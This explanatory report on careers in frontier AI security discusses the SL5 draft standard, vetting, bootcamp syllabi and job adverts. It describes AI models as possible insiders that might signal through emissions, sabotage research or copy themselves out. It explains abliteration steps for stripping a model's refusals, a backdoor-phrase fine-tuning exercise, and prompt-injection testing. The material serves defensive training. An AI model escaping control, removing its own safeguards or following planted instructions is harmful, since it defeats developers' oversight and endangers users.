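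Suspicion can easily fall on a whole nationality. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, led to a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. In April 2025, Chhabria said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the Ding case if it had involved another country (Law360's *USA v. Ding*). He later rejected a defence claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

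Nationality is also a poor way to find thieves. If a developer employs 1,000 people from one country and one of them is stealing, a rule that treats them all as suspects is wrong about 999 of them. It also misses any thief who isn't from that country. Anthony Levandowski took secrets from Google's self-driving car project before joining Uber, an American company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the judge called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen. He sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison, but the president later pardoned him.

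Researchers who expect to be treated as suspects may go to a competitor, possibly one in China. This loss is hard to measure because a person who never applies leaves no record. Developers also lose recruits to faster offers when vetting is slow.

Even so, the case for vetting is strong. Ding needed no hacking skill to take thousands of pages, and a company can't recover knowledge once a rival has learnt it. Identity checks are little trouble for honest applicants. Continued monitoring is harder to justify for a whole company, but a developer could limit it to people with access to model weights or its most valuable methods, and apply the same rules to all of them regardless of nationality. The developer would still have to explain those rules to other staff, including an intern whose former boss might ask them to scan a badge.

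## The SL5 draft standard for defending against states

Vetting and door records can catch one dishonest employee, but a foreign state could recruit several while also attacking the network, the hardware and the suppliers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart and colleagues is a draft plan for surviving such an attack. It borrows heavily from how the US government protects classified information, so people from defence and intelligence will find it more familiar than any other part of frontier AI security.

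### Who wrote it, and for which attacker

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025 inside a US nonprofit, the Institute for Security and Technology. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by the institute, names Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, and Lisa Thiergart as the task force's leaders. Thiergart came from machine learning and AI governance rather than classified work. According to a MATS profile, she now runs Security Level 5 as a separate organisation, which is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI developers.

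The group grew from about 40 people in May 2025 to a technical track of about 100, including government specialists, data-centre operators and security engineers from AI developers. A separate track of executives advised on direction. The draft's acknowledgements include Jason Clinton of Anthropic, OpenAI's security chief Dane Stuckey and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA. They also include Jarrah Bloomfield, who wrote the 80,000 Hours career review and now works at Anthropic. According to the draft, the people listed don't necessarily endorse its contents.

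The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They spend years on the operation, have up to $1 billion, and can use access that their state has built up over decades. Spending $1 billion on a single target would take more than a quarter of the budget RAND reported for all US military cyber operations in 2020.

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly still at or just below SL3. Version 0.1 of the standard, published in March 2026 and updated in June, therefore covers what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff.

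The SL5 draft standard is mainly intended for a developer close to automating its own AI research. It assumes that such a company will earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This assumption matters because the protected network has no publicly accessible parts, so a developer couldn't offer a model inside it through an ordinary API.

### Filling in the blanks of NIST SP 800-53

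NIST SP 800-53 is the US government's catalogue of security controls. Each control has a number and a short instruction, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in. Control PE-3(8), for example, calls for access control vestibules, which are small rooms between two interlocking doors, at locations the organisation chooses. The SL5 draft fills in this blank with every entrance and exit of a protected area, and adds sensors that detect a second person slipping through.

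A document that fills in and supplements the catalogue in this way is called an overlay. Many high-security organisations already use the catalogue, so an overlay shows their staff only what they would have to change. The June web edition by Thiergart and colleagues has 43 controls in ten of the catalogue's families.

Most of the remaining controls will come from Impact Level 6. *SL5 Control Catalog*, a prototype of the full list, describes this as the US Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information. By contrast, NIST (2026) assumes in an outline of its AI overlays that an organisation has only the catalogue's moderate set of controls. An engineer from a defence cloud has therefore already worked with most of the controls SL5 starts from, while one from an ordinary company may have to learn them.

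The short list can also mislead, because a developer that met all 43 controls would still lack most of what SL5 requires. Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet mapped their controls to Impact Level 6.

### Weight enclaves inside an air gap

The draft's SL5 Network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network, but it can span several sites, including an office in San Francisco far from the data centre. Researchers write and test code there, and AI models run experiments on confined machines with few privileges.

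This network contains the weight enclaves, which hold the protected weights and whatever needs direct access to them. Training, fine-tuning, inference and studies of a model's internal workings all happen there. Each enclave stays within one facility, and no network directly links the enclaves. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run inside, and the draft bans interactive coding. A researcher who is used to typing a command, looking at the result and typing another would have to submit a finished program and wait.

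The link between two sites of the SL5 Network passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. An attacker who finds a flaw in one supplier's device still has to get past the other. This is the NSA's "Rule of Two", which lets agencies protect classified traffic with commercial products. The NSA also certifies stronger devices, but only governments and their contractors can get them, and the draft leaves open whether the commercial ones are good enough. A second device also adds a second point of failure, since each is supposed to cut the link if it breaks. The draft doesn't specify how to design backups.

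### How slow the way out must be

Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. Anthropic's egress limit is meant to give staff time to notice a theft, but the SL5 limit has to work even if nobody notices. Thiergart and colleagues list the right threshold as an open question because it depends on the size of the model and how long the attacker is willing to wait.

The limit might have to be tight for the two-terabyte model from the earlier example. Even at 1 megabit a second, an attacker prepared to spend years could steal the whole model. If the attacker compressed it fourfold, the developer would have to set the limit at roughly 25 kilobits a second to make the theft take five years.

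At four bytes a token, that leaves about 780 tokens a second for the whole enclave. Fifteen AI agents each writing 50 tokens a second would use nearly all of it, and a developer that has automated its research may want to run thousands. A developer could set the limit five times as high if it expected the model to be worthless after one year instead of five.

The draft suggests several ways to save bandwidth. The enclave could strip out the model's written reasoning before it sends an answer, or send only the combined results of many tests. The protected model could also send less capable models a short research plan to carry out. All this assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs people need, and the draft says developers need other controls where that isn't true.

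Luis Cosio, another author, posted about more extreme experiments on the forum Hacker News in January 2026, under the name luiscosio. These were prototypes in which people reach a model only through a very narrow channel, such as a serial cable or sound. He added that this isn't practical for today's models.

### Rooms built to intelligence-agency rules

US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence in SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), which follow a directive called ICD 705. The draft applies a subset of those rules to its "Red Zones", the areas that contain SL5 Network equipment or give access to it. A Red Zone's walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier that muffles speech. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones, and allows windows only where safety codes require them. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive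 material is lying in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away.

TEMPEST, the government's programme against spying on the radio signals that computers give off, requires shielding and filtered power. The draft also puts enclave machines in shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. One new reason for this is that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its machine's emissions to send messages. The draft leaves open whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

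The draft is stricter than the rules for SCIFs in one respect. It requires hardened, alarmed conduit around every cable that carries enclave traffic out of a Red Zone, even if the traffic is encrypted.

In another it is weaker, because the developer's own security chief or site manager approves the room. The SL5 draft standard asks whether this gives any meaningful assurance. That's a good question, because the developer may need its new data centre open by the end of the month.

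The facility rules are still changing. At a July workshop held by NIST (2026), Cosio presented AI705, an overlay that adapts ICD 705 to AI data centres, and RAND presented a standard for SL3, a nearer goal for most developers. Staff from the Defense Department's supercomputing programme chaired several sessions, and NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), published the same month, compared AI data centres with scientific supercomputers. Experience protecting government supercomputers is therefore a second way into this work, besides experience with SCIFs.

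### Five tiers of staff

Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form that applicants for a US security clearance complete. The obligations grow with access:

| Level | What it adds |
| --- | --- |
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard confidentiality agreement and an acknowledgement of monitoring |
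| SenL-3 | Reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees, notice of travel, and acceptance of two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians of weights, intensive monitoring, and restrictions after leaving |

The company repeats its checks every 18 months for SenL-1 and every 13 months for SenL-5. Any operation on the weights that needs two people must include a SenL-5 custodian.

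The reporting rules for the middle levels would have covered Linwei Ding's job offer from Rongshu and his long stays in China, but he might not have reported them. Such rules help mostly when someone checks the reports against travel records, company registers or a web search in the right language.

A defence engineer would probably notice that the room rules are hard to apply to ordinary researchers. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, yet every place where people use the SL5 Network has to be in a Red Zone. If the rules are read literally, an ordinary researcher would need either the clearance meant for custodians of the weights or to be escorted by a custodian all day. A developer would have to give SenL-5 to many more people than the name suggests, or write separate rules for offices.

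### Where defence experience applies

ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, argued in 2025 that protecting advanced AI takes the same tools as protecting classified programmes. For many of the draft's controls, this is right:

| Control | Where a defence engineer has met it | What is different here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air-gapped network | Classified networks | Researchers constantly need new code and data from outside |
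| Shielded rooms and racks | SCIFs and TEMPEST | The company approves its own rooms |
| Two encryptors in a row | NSA rules for commercial products | The best government devices may be unavailable |
| Two-person rule | Handling of secret keys and materials | One of the requests may come from an AI agent |
| Tiered vetting | Security clearances | The company can't see government records |
| Hardware inspection | Defence purchasing | Trusted government chip suppliers serve private firms only on government contracts |

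Recruits from defence also have habits to unlearn. In a talk in May 2025, Thiergart named four government practices that she thought wouldn't work at an AI developer. Clearances take too long, and strict compartments would reduce productivity too much. Developers depend on many foreign staff whom they can't replace with US citizens, and engineers won't move to the desert to live beside a data centre. She proposed reusing what the government already has where possible and inventing the rest.

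The office sites on the SL5 Network are one such adaptation, since they let engineers stay in the city. The draft lists as an open question how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard.

### Screening data and splitting a training run

Classified networks have guarded entry points that check incoming files for malware. The SL5 draft applies the same arrangement to training data, prompts, code and everything else a model might read. Outside data arrives in a physically separate staging area, where software screens it. People then review at least a sample of what the software flags.

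The entry point has a precedent, but inspecting data for poisoned documents does not, because a poisoned document may be ordinary text with no harmful instructions for a scanner to find. The SL5 draft standard treats such text as malicious code and says that no detector works well enough against a sophisticated attacker. It tells developers to fund research on better detectors and to record which version screened each piece of data so that they can screen it again later.

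The human review would also take a lot of work. The largest dataset in the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues had 260 billion tokens, equivalent to about 155 million documents as long as the study's average poisoned document. If the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, a reviewer who spent a minute on each would need more than a year of full-time work. Frontier models train on far more text, and in that study 250 bad documents were enough to poison a model.

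Training one model at several sites is another problem that defence experience doesn't solve. The sites have to exchange weight updates, which can be as large as the weights, and the bandwidth limit rules out sending them over a network. Under the draft, staff would carry them between enclaves on encrypted drives.

The defence sector has long used couriers, and they can move plenty of data. One two-terabyte drive a day matches a connection of about 185 megabits a second. But daily deliveries are too slow for an ordinary training run, in which machines exchange results after every step. A 60-day run would allow only about 60 exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some reinforcement learning might work at this pace. They also ask whether a long-distance network link can be secured well enough to make couriers unnecessary. A network engineer could help answer that, but redesigning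 a run around daily deliveries would require knowing how training works.

The draft also treats the AI models themselves as possible insiders that might sabotage research or copy themselves out. The bandwidth limit and confined machines should hinder a model as much as a spy, but this version has no measures specific to misaligned models. Counterintelligence officers are used to looking for debt, resentment and foreign relatives when they assess people, and that experience won't help much in assessing a model.

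### Can a company vet its own staff?

The first open question in the SL5 draft standard is whether private vetting can ever be good enough. An employer can interview referees and search public records, but it can't ask an intelligence service whether an applicant has met a foreign agent, which is what it most needs to know if a state is planning to recruit its staff.

The law also makes it harder to vet candidates. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that a California employer who commissions an outside investigation of a candidate must disclose its scope, get written consent and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. A company is unlikely to want a suspected spy to read why it suspects them. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the US Senate that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence.

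Foreign staff make the question more pressing. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It recommends judging them by their contacts, their conduct and how much damage their access could do, rather than by nationality.

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies, which may include help with vetting. Just Security suggests that agencies could keep the sensitive information and give the developer only a recommendation. That would avoid the problem of the report, but the company would have to act on evidence it couldn't see, and an employee wrongly refused access would find it hard to object.

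Others want a larger government role. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* recommends that the NSA and the government's AI standards centre explore ways to make the highest security levels achievable for companies. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the federal government should treat the security of AI developers as its own responsibility, not as a business decision.

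Private vetting alone is very unlikely to be enough against the attacker described in the draft. Government vetting might not be enough either, since Edward Snowden had a clearance when he copied the NSA's files. The two-person rule and the bandwidth limit are valuable because they still offer some protection when vetting fails.

### Would this slow research too much?

One objection is that researchers who can't browse the web, install a new library or experiment directly on a model will work more slowly, and that a competitor with looser rules will overtake them. Developers have felt this pressure before. Former insiders cited in a 2025 report, which TIME covered in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, blamed weak controls at many AI developers on a preference for speed over security.

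Thiergart and colleagues reply partly through the design, which applies the strictest rules only inside the enclaves. The wider SL5 Network allows quick experiments with code that nobody has fully reviewed, and less dangerous models can stay outside the enclaves. Developers also don't have to work this way yet. They are supposed to prepare the buildings and chips first, then switch to SL5 when a model becomes dangerous enough.

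Thiergart also argued in her talk that a developer can lose the race because of weak security. If two countries are close to automating AI research, each has a strong reason to sabotage the other. A developer that lost weeks or months to sabotage at that point might never catch up.

The reply is convincing about preparation, which costs money but takes little research time. It is less convincing about working under SL5, because the draft doesn't estimate the slowdown. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology is enough to build an SL5 facility for running a finished model, but that the facility's fixed software and limited connections make it unsuitable for general use. These limits would probably hamper research more, because researchers change their software all the time. A developer would also have to accept the slowdown just when its models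 had begun to speed up its research, which is when it would be most tempted to wait another month.

Reducing some of the uncertainty takes little effort. The forum post *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* recommends starting with slow work that doesn't disturb anyone, such as laying network cables that nobody uses yet. A security team could also record, with employees' consent, which websites they rely on. A recruit from a classified network could start on that in the first month, and the list would show which outside services the lab would need to replace before researchers lose access to them.

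## The AI Security Bootcamp's syllabus and developers' job advertisements

Advisers disagree about how much machine learning a security professional needs to know to move into frontier AI security. 80,000 Hours calls the necessary AI knowledge "mostly conceptual", thinks people can teach it to themselves, and describes a basic understanding of AI systems as helpful but "emphatically not required". The organisers of the AI Security Bootcamp, a short course that has run in London and Singapore, argue that traditional security training doesn't cover the new ways AI systems fail or come under attack.

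These two claims are partly compatible, because a gap in someone's knowledge can be real and still take little time to close. The organisers in Singapore planned to cover the missing material in seven days plus some preparation, and they didn't expect participants to know any machine learning. Ten years of incident response experience would take far longer to teach. 80,000 Hours also accepts that AI security needs "novel approaches and techniques".

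They differ more about depth. Conceptual knowledge might mean knowing what a checkpoint is and why its theft can't be undone. The bootcamp's organisers have participants attack and defend models themselves, so they evidently think concepts aren't enough. Even 80,000 Hours says that people with both deep security experience and a real understanding of modern machine learning are among the hardest recruits to find. Its "not required" is best read as advice about getting a first job in the field.

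There is some independent evidence of a gap. Trail of Bits, a security company, reported in *Announcing AI/ML safety and security trainings* (2024) that its clients' security teams lacked knowledge of the overlap between machine learning and systems security. But the company was selling a course to fill the gap, and it was describing companies that deploy AI rather than train frontier models.

### London in 2025, Singapore in 2026

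The first bootcamp taught security to people who already knew AI. *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* (Gade, Michelfeit and Li, 2025) advertised 20 places in London from 4 to 29 August 2025. Applicants needed deep learning experience and had to be comfortable with Python, but a security background was optional.

The course began with cryptography, Linux security and breaking network protocols. It moved on to containers, the supply chain and application security, and then to attacks on models. On a typical day, participants heard a lecture about a notable flaw or attack and worked in pairs on exercises until dinner. Gade and colleagues planned for each participant to spend the optional last week working with a mentor to build a defence, reproduce a known attack in a controlled setting, or break into a system with permission.

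The Singapore bootcamp, held from 20 to 26 April 2026, reversed this. It had 10 to 12 places for security professionals with at least five years of hands-on experience, and the organisers sent participants material on machine learning beforehand. Pranav Gade, a research engineer, led the programme again. Nitzan Shulman, who had spent more than six years in security research, led the security side.

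The participants included security professionals from Meta, Microsoft, LinkedIn, IBM and Niantic, and PhD researchers from Cambridge and Berkeley, according to *AI Safety x Cybersecurity Meetup*, the notice for an evening event that week.

The reversal suggests that the organisers came to see experienced security staff as the people they could prepare fastest. That would fit the change at 80,000 Hours, which now recommends the career mainly to such people. But the reason may simply be that the course overlapped with Black Hat Asia and ended just before DEF CON Singapore, two security conferences that bring many practitioners to the city. Other organisers still teach in the original direction. AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security*, for example, takes two to six weeks and doesn't require a security background.

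The four-week London course probably had only about twice as much compulsory teaching time as the seven-day Singapore course, so their lengths don't show that security takes four times as long to learn as AI. The London course seems to have met only on weekdays, and its last week was optional, which leaves 15 compulsory days. The Singapore course ran through the weekend. Both courses also expected preparation at home, which could have taken any amount of time.

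The two groups also had different amounts of time available. Most people with full-time security jobs can't take a month off, whereas Gade and colleagues expected some of the London participants to be students. The courses had different aims too, since London gave participants weeks of practice in basic skills and Singapore moved quickly through a wide range of subjects. Comparing the difficulty of the two subjects would require testing both groups afterwards on tasks from a real job.

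There seems to be no public record of such a test, or of what participants went on to do. The bootcamps had at most 32 places between them, so they couldn't have supplied much evidence. The syllabus is more useful as a list of what two experienced organisers thought a security professional was missing.

### The Singapore syllabus, day by day

The table sorts the syllabus by how familiar it would be to an experienced cloud or enterprise engineer. "Familiar" topics might come up in a job at a bank. "Adapted" topics apply a known method to something unusual, and "new" topics depend on how a model learns or behaves.

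| Day | Familiar | Adapted | New |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Threat modelling | Application and infrastructure security | Theft of models and tampering with them; planning attacks on an AI system and defences against them | Misaligned models; backdoors; guarantees that developers keep to agreed rules |
| 2. Attacks on models and data | – | Protecting weights, training data and customers' data | Inputs altered to fool a model; backdoors and fine-tuning attacks; extraction of weights; watermarks in a model's output |
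| 3. Language models | – | Prompt injection; flaws in how text becomes tokens; the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools | Jailbreaks; filters and probes that watch a model; removing behaviour by editing weights |
| 4. Infrastructure | Flaws in Nvidia's container software | GPU isolation and confidential computing; sandboxes | – |
| 5. Weights and verification | – | RAND's study of weight theft; using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about software, to verify outputs | Detecting a model that runs outside its developer's control |
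| 6. Data centres | Power, networks and physical security; vetting staff | Threats to the whole system that trains and runs a model | – |
| 7. Control and governance | Hardware supply chains | Rules for the use of hardware | Containing a model that may act against its developer; detecting breaches of AI treaties |

An experienced engineer would find most of the new material on days 2, 3 and 7, and none on days 4 and 6, though this would vary with the engineer's background. For example, someone who has designed secure phones would find much of confidential computing familiar but might have more to learn on day 6.

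The new topics also differ in how much machine learning they require. People can learn a lot about jailbreaks by typing requests into a chatbot. Other topics, such as "abliteration", a way of removing a model's tendency to refuse, require access to the model's internal calculations. An engineer runs the model on requests that it refuses and on others that it answers, and records its internal values each time. Subtracting the average for one set of requests from the average for the other gives a direction that roughly represents refusal. The engineer then alters the weights so that the model can no longer produce internal values along that direction. This requires averages and some linear algebra, which many engineers last used at university, but far less training than a research degree.

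The adapted topics can mislead because they only partly resemble older work. Prompt injection looks like SQL injection, an attack in which a website runs a visitor's text as a database command. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the text separately. A language model processes its instructions and a stranger's document as one sequence of tokens, so no equally clean separation exists. An engineer who relies on the comparison may expect a patch that never comes, when it is safer to limit what the model can do after an attack succeeds.

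The syllabus covers 26 topics, nearly four a day, which allows about two hours for each in an eight-hour day. That is enough time to learn to follow a colleague's argument about backdoor detection, but too little to learn to invent a detector.

The organisers made the syllabus broad because they thought existing courses concentrated too much on prompt injection and jailbreaks. An eight-hour course that the security company SpecterOps launched with OpenAI covers both subjects (Lagonsin, 2026, *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course*). Someone who took only that course would miss most of what the bootcamp taught about protecting a developer's model weights.

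### What Anthropic asks of security staff

Job advertisements are better evidence of what an employer requires than courses are, because a developer that demands unnecessary knowledge turns away people it needs. The advertisements here all come from Anthropic, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have different requirements.

Several of the jobs involve protecting training infrastructure. In September 2026, Anthropic advertised a post on the team that decides how people and programs prove their identity to the training systems and designs the cryptography protecting weights and training data. Its *AI Platform Security Engineer* covers large AI clusters and the process for releasing code. Another Anthropic post involves hardening operating systems without losing the performance that training needs.

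The hardware jobs involve lower layers of the system. Anthropic's *Platform Hardware Security* covers firmware and attestation. Anthropic says a related vacancy is for a manager who will deal with chip makers and lead engineers who check that processors, accelerators and their supporting chips start up with approved code. The company also wants people to attack its equipment. Its advertisement for *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security* (2026) first appeared in July.

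Anthropic's *Security Engineer* (2025) describes a detection and response post for people who watch for intruders. Its *Insider Risk Investigator* is for someone who can investigate both people and technical evidence. Other Anthropic posts are further from the models. *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026) covers employees' devices and accounts, *Area Lead, Data Center Security Operations* (2026) covers guards and buildings, and *Audit, Security GRC* (2026) covers proving that the company keeps its security commitments.

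| Job | Experience or main work | Closest background | Yearly pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corporate security engineer | Hands-on device security, Python, and managing accounts and access | Enterprise | $320,000–405,000 |
| Detection and response engineer | Three years of software engineering, five of detection, incident response or threat hunting, or both; knowledge of cloud systems | Cloud, enterprise | $300,000–405,000 |
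| AI platform security engineer | 5 to 15 years | Cloud | $300,000–405,000 |
| Platform hardware security engineer | Eight years of systems security, at least five of them on firmware and hardware | Hardware | $405,000 |
| Insider risk investigator | Investigating people and technical evidence | Defence and intelligence, financial | $245,000–305,000 |
| Data-centre security lead | Running physical security with guards, site operators and local responders | Defence and intelligence | $290,000–365,000 |
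| Security auditor | Quarterly audits under common standards for security and health data | Financial, enterprise | $255,000–270,000 |

The hardware figures come from two Anthropic postings for the same job. The eight-year requirement is in one, and the pay is in the other, which is from July 2026. The investigator's pay comes from a later Anthropic posting.

The minimum qualifications in Anthropic's corporate security advertisement are experience of securing devices, programming, knowledge of access control, good judgement about threats, and care for the company's mission. They don't include machine learning. The preferred qualifications include having built security tools with language models, and judgement about which work to give to a model. They also include experience of introducing a restriction to a large workforce by finding out what it will break, offering people another way to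 work, and only then enforcing it.

Anthropic also treats machine learning as an advantage for another security job, where strong candidates "may" have a record of applying it to security problems. The company's threat-intelligence job involves work familiar to an analyst at a bank, including hunting for intruders, taking malware apart and exchanging warnings with other companies, as well as contact with government partners.

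Anthropic's *Senior Security Software Engineer, Detection & Response Platform* is an exception. This engineer develops detection systems that use machine learning and handles large amounts of security data, so they would probably need some practical knowledge of training and testing models. A data engineer from a fraud team might have more of the relevant knowledge than a language model researcher, because the job is to find rare suspicious events.

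These jobs often involve using AI, which is a different skill from understanding how to train it. Anthropic expects insider-risk investigators to analyse data with Claude, and auditors to direct Claude in testing controls continuously. Security staff at any company can practise using AI in their current jobs. This will show them how a model makes mistakes when it reads logs, though it won't teach them how someone might poison a training set.

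The company also has to manage AI agents. *Team Pillars*, apparently a guide for applicants to Anthropic's security engineering team, describes agents that work alone for hours as "a new class of identity" alongside human users. An access-control specialist can already issue short-lived credentials to a program, but has to learn how much an agent's actions can vary when its instructions stay the same, since this determines how narrow its permissions should be.

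The advertised salaries give little sign of a premium for machine learning. Anthropic offers $320,000 to $405,000 for the corporate security engineer, whose work includes securing laptops. It offered the same range for a senior post on the team protecting weights and training data. The comparison is rough because each range covers people of different seniority.

Demand for conventional experience may even be growing. Anthropic explains in its advertisement for a *Data Center Security Engineer* that it is moving from renting computing power to operating its own machines on a large scale. It wants a team to handle the security that a big cloud provider would have handled. People who have done this work at such a provider are well qualified, even if they have never trained a model.

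Some of these people may be hard to find. Anthropic's *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2025) appeared in January 2025, and the company was still updating it 19 months later. That doesn't prove a shortage, because Anthropic may have been hiring several people through the same advertisement.

### Getting the job and doing it well

A job advertisement lists what someone needs when they start, and the job may require more later. If few people know both security and machine learning, an AI developer can't insist on both and has to teach one of them. Anthropic's research residency doesn't require a background in machine learning, but it sets aside time for residents to study it. So when an advertisement says a skill isn't required, the employer may expect to teach it.

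Some of the industry's security leaders also built their careers elsewhere. Anthropic's Jason Clinton came from Google, and OpenAI's Aristedes Mahairas had a long career at the FBI. Their careers show that developers will give senior posts to people from outside the field, but hardly anyone could have had a long career in frontier AI security when they were hired. Leaders can also rely on specialists, which the only security engineer on a training cluster can't do.

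Security engineers often need to understand machine learning when they disagree with a researcher. If the researcher says that a control will ruin a training run, the engineer has to judge whether that is true. An engineer who meets every minimum qualification but can't make that judgment may give up a workable control or impose one that ruins the run.

80,000 Hours therefore seems right about corporate security, insider investigations, audits and physical security, where a few days of study should be enough to start. Platform and hardware engineers need a working knowledge of training and inference, which they can build while doing the job. The bootcamp's claim is strongest for work on the model itself, such as finding backdoors or containing a misaligned model, because not knowing machine learning would limit what someone could do from the first week.

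### A study order for an experienced engineer

An engineer with several years in security can apply for jobs while studying. They should first draw the path of one model from its training data to its customers, marking each place where the weights exist unencrypted and everyone who can read them there. This is ordinary threat modelling, but it requires the engineer to learn what tokens, checkpoints and inference are. An auditor or insider-risk investigator could stop after this exercise and spend the remaining time learning what a researcher's normal working day looks like in the logs.

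The next exercise is to load and run a small open model. A model with a billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 gigabytes and will run on most recent laptops. The engineer should download it in the safetensors format, record its hash, disconnect the network and ask it some questions. They can then check which libraries the program loaded and whether another administrator could copy the weights from memory. Asking the same question several times shows how much the answers vary, which matters when writing rules to detect unusual behaviour.

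Fine-tuning the model comes next. Full fine-tuning needs much more memory than running the model, because the software also has to store how each weight should change and a record of recent changes. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per weight, or 16 gigabytes for this model. A method called LoRA uses less memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices beside each large one. A large matrix measuring 2,048 by 2,048 has about 4.2 million numbers, while two matrices measuring 2,048 by 8 and 8 by 2,048 have 32,768 in total, or 0.8% as many.

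LoRA also produces files small enough to steal quickly. At that ratio, the new matrices for the whole model would make a file of about 16 megabytes, which a thief could send out in around two minutes under a 1-megabit-per-second limit. The thief would still need the original model, but might already have it if its developer had published it. An engineer who has made such a file is less likely to assume that everything valuable on a training cluster is enormous.

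The engineer can then fine-tune the model again with a few hundred examples that make it misbehave after a secret phrase, and give the model to a colleague who doesn't know the phrase. If the colleague's tests find nothing, both will understand why a clean test report is weak evidence. Repeating the exercise with the training examples available is also worthwhile, since searching them may reveal the phrase in minutes.

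In the last general exercise, the engineer lets the model read documents and use one harmless tool, such as a program that writes to a test folder. They hide an instruction in a document and see whether the model follows it. They then try to prevent this, first by rewriting the model's own instructions and then by removing its permission to write. A small model may obey the hidden instruction however carefully they word its own, but it can't write to a folder that the operating system has closed to it.

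What to study next depends on the job. Someone applying for infrastructure work should run a training job across several machines, and a fraud specialist should distil a small model. Someone who wants to research backdoors or AI control needs linear algebra and practice at examining a model's internal calculations, and may want a full university course, such as *CY 4100* at Northeastern University (Oprea, 2025). A hardware specialist can go straight to attestation and leave the mathematics until they need it to answer a colleague's question.

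## Fellowships, career grants and events for security professionals

Fellowships offer some pay and supervision, which engineers don't get when they study alone. Grants can replace a lost salary, and conferences introduce people to possible employers. Several of these now invite security professionals. However, the fellowships mostly prepare people for research, while the field's biggest shortage is of experienced engineers.

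### The people the field is missing

The estimate that about 120 people have done significant work on AI infrastructure security comes from a survey that Chaver carried out for Coefficient Giving. Chaver recommends five problems that are important for preventing catastrophes and have few people working on them. The first, protecting models from theft and tampering, takes up two rows of this table:

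| Problem | Example of the work | Estimated contributors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping weights and algorithms secret | Putting SL5 into practice | 30–40 |
| Preventing tampering with models | Recording where training data came from | 30–50 |
| Stopping unauthorised use | Checking who is using a model | 2–10 |
| Verifying how others use computing power | Confirming what a data centre is training or running | 20–30 |
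| Getting work from AI systems that may not be trustworthy | Giving AI agents narrow permissions | 5–15 |
| Catching AI systems that run outside their developer's control | Monitoring the edge of a developer's network | 1–5 |

Chaver listed organisations and estimated how many people at each had contributed. The low estimates add up to 88 and the high ones to 150, so 120 is the middle of a wide range. The list probably missed independent researchers and unpublished projects. Someone who helped for a month counts as much as someone who works on nothing else, which is why Chaver's full-time equivalent is at most half as large.

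It is also unclear who counts as a contributor. Anthropic's security team alone had a few dozen members in early 2024, about as many as the first row gives for all organisations combined. Chaver presumably counted people who develop new protections and left out most of those who run existing ones. The table is therefore a poor guide to the number of jobs, but still useful for comparing problems. Chaver estimates that 150 to 200 people work on securing critical infrastructure against AI-assisted attacks. Even if every figure is wrong by a factor of three, far fewer people work on catching AI systems that have escaped control.

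Besides mid-career engineers, Chaver finds a shortage of people who can write technical standards or start new organisations. Policy institutes such as RAND are the most mature part of the field, though they could also use more staff with security experience. The field is weakest at turning proposals into technology that an AI developer could install. Outside the developers themselves, there are often no organisations that could do this. A programme that teaches security engineers to write research papers may therefore do less to reduce the shortage than one that leads to a working tool.

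### Heron's part-time fellowship

The Heron AI Security Initiative advises security professionals who are considering a move into AI security. It also runs a research fellowship with Apart Research, a nonprofit that organises AI safety research projects. Heron's head of cyber, Nitzan Shulman, led the security side of the Singapore bootcamp.

According to *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, a notice on an effective altruism opportunities board, the fellowship lasts four months and is mainly remote. Fellows work in small teams with an expert adviser for 8 to 30 hours a week. They can also meet at shared offices in London, Tel Aviv and San Francisco. They are expected to produce a publishable result, an open-source prototype or a technical report. Heron requires a strong background in cybersecurity or cryptography but no experience with AI.

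A second notice, *AI Security Fellowship*, lists AI infrastructure security, attacks on models, and technical AI governance as research areas. It also mentions that fellows get access to computing power and paid AI models. The board warns that AI wrote the text of both notices, so applicants should check the details with Heron.

Applicants to Heron AI Security choose from a list of projects instead of proposing their own. On the application form, they rank three projects, describe their speciality and years of experience, and provide a work sample if they can. Someone whose previous work is secret can therefore still apply. Applicants also state how many hours a week they can realistically work and whether they may legally work as contractors. The contractor question could exclude someone whose visa ties them to one employer.

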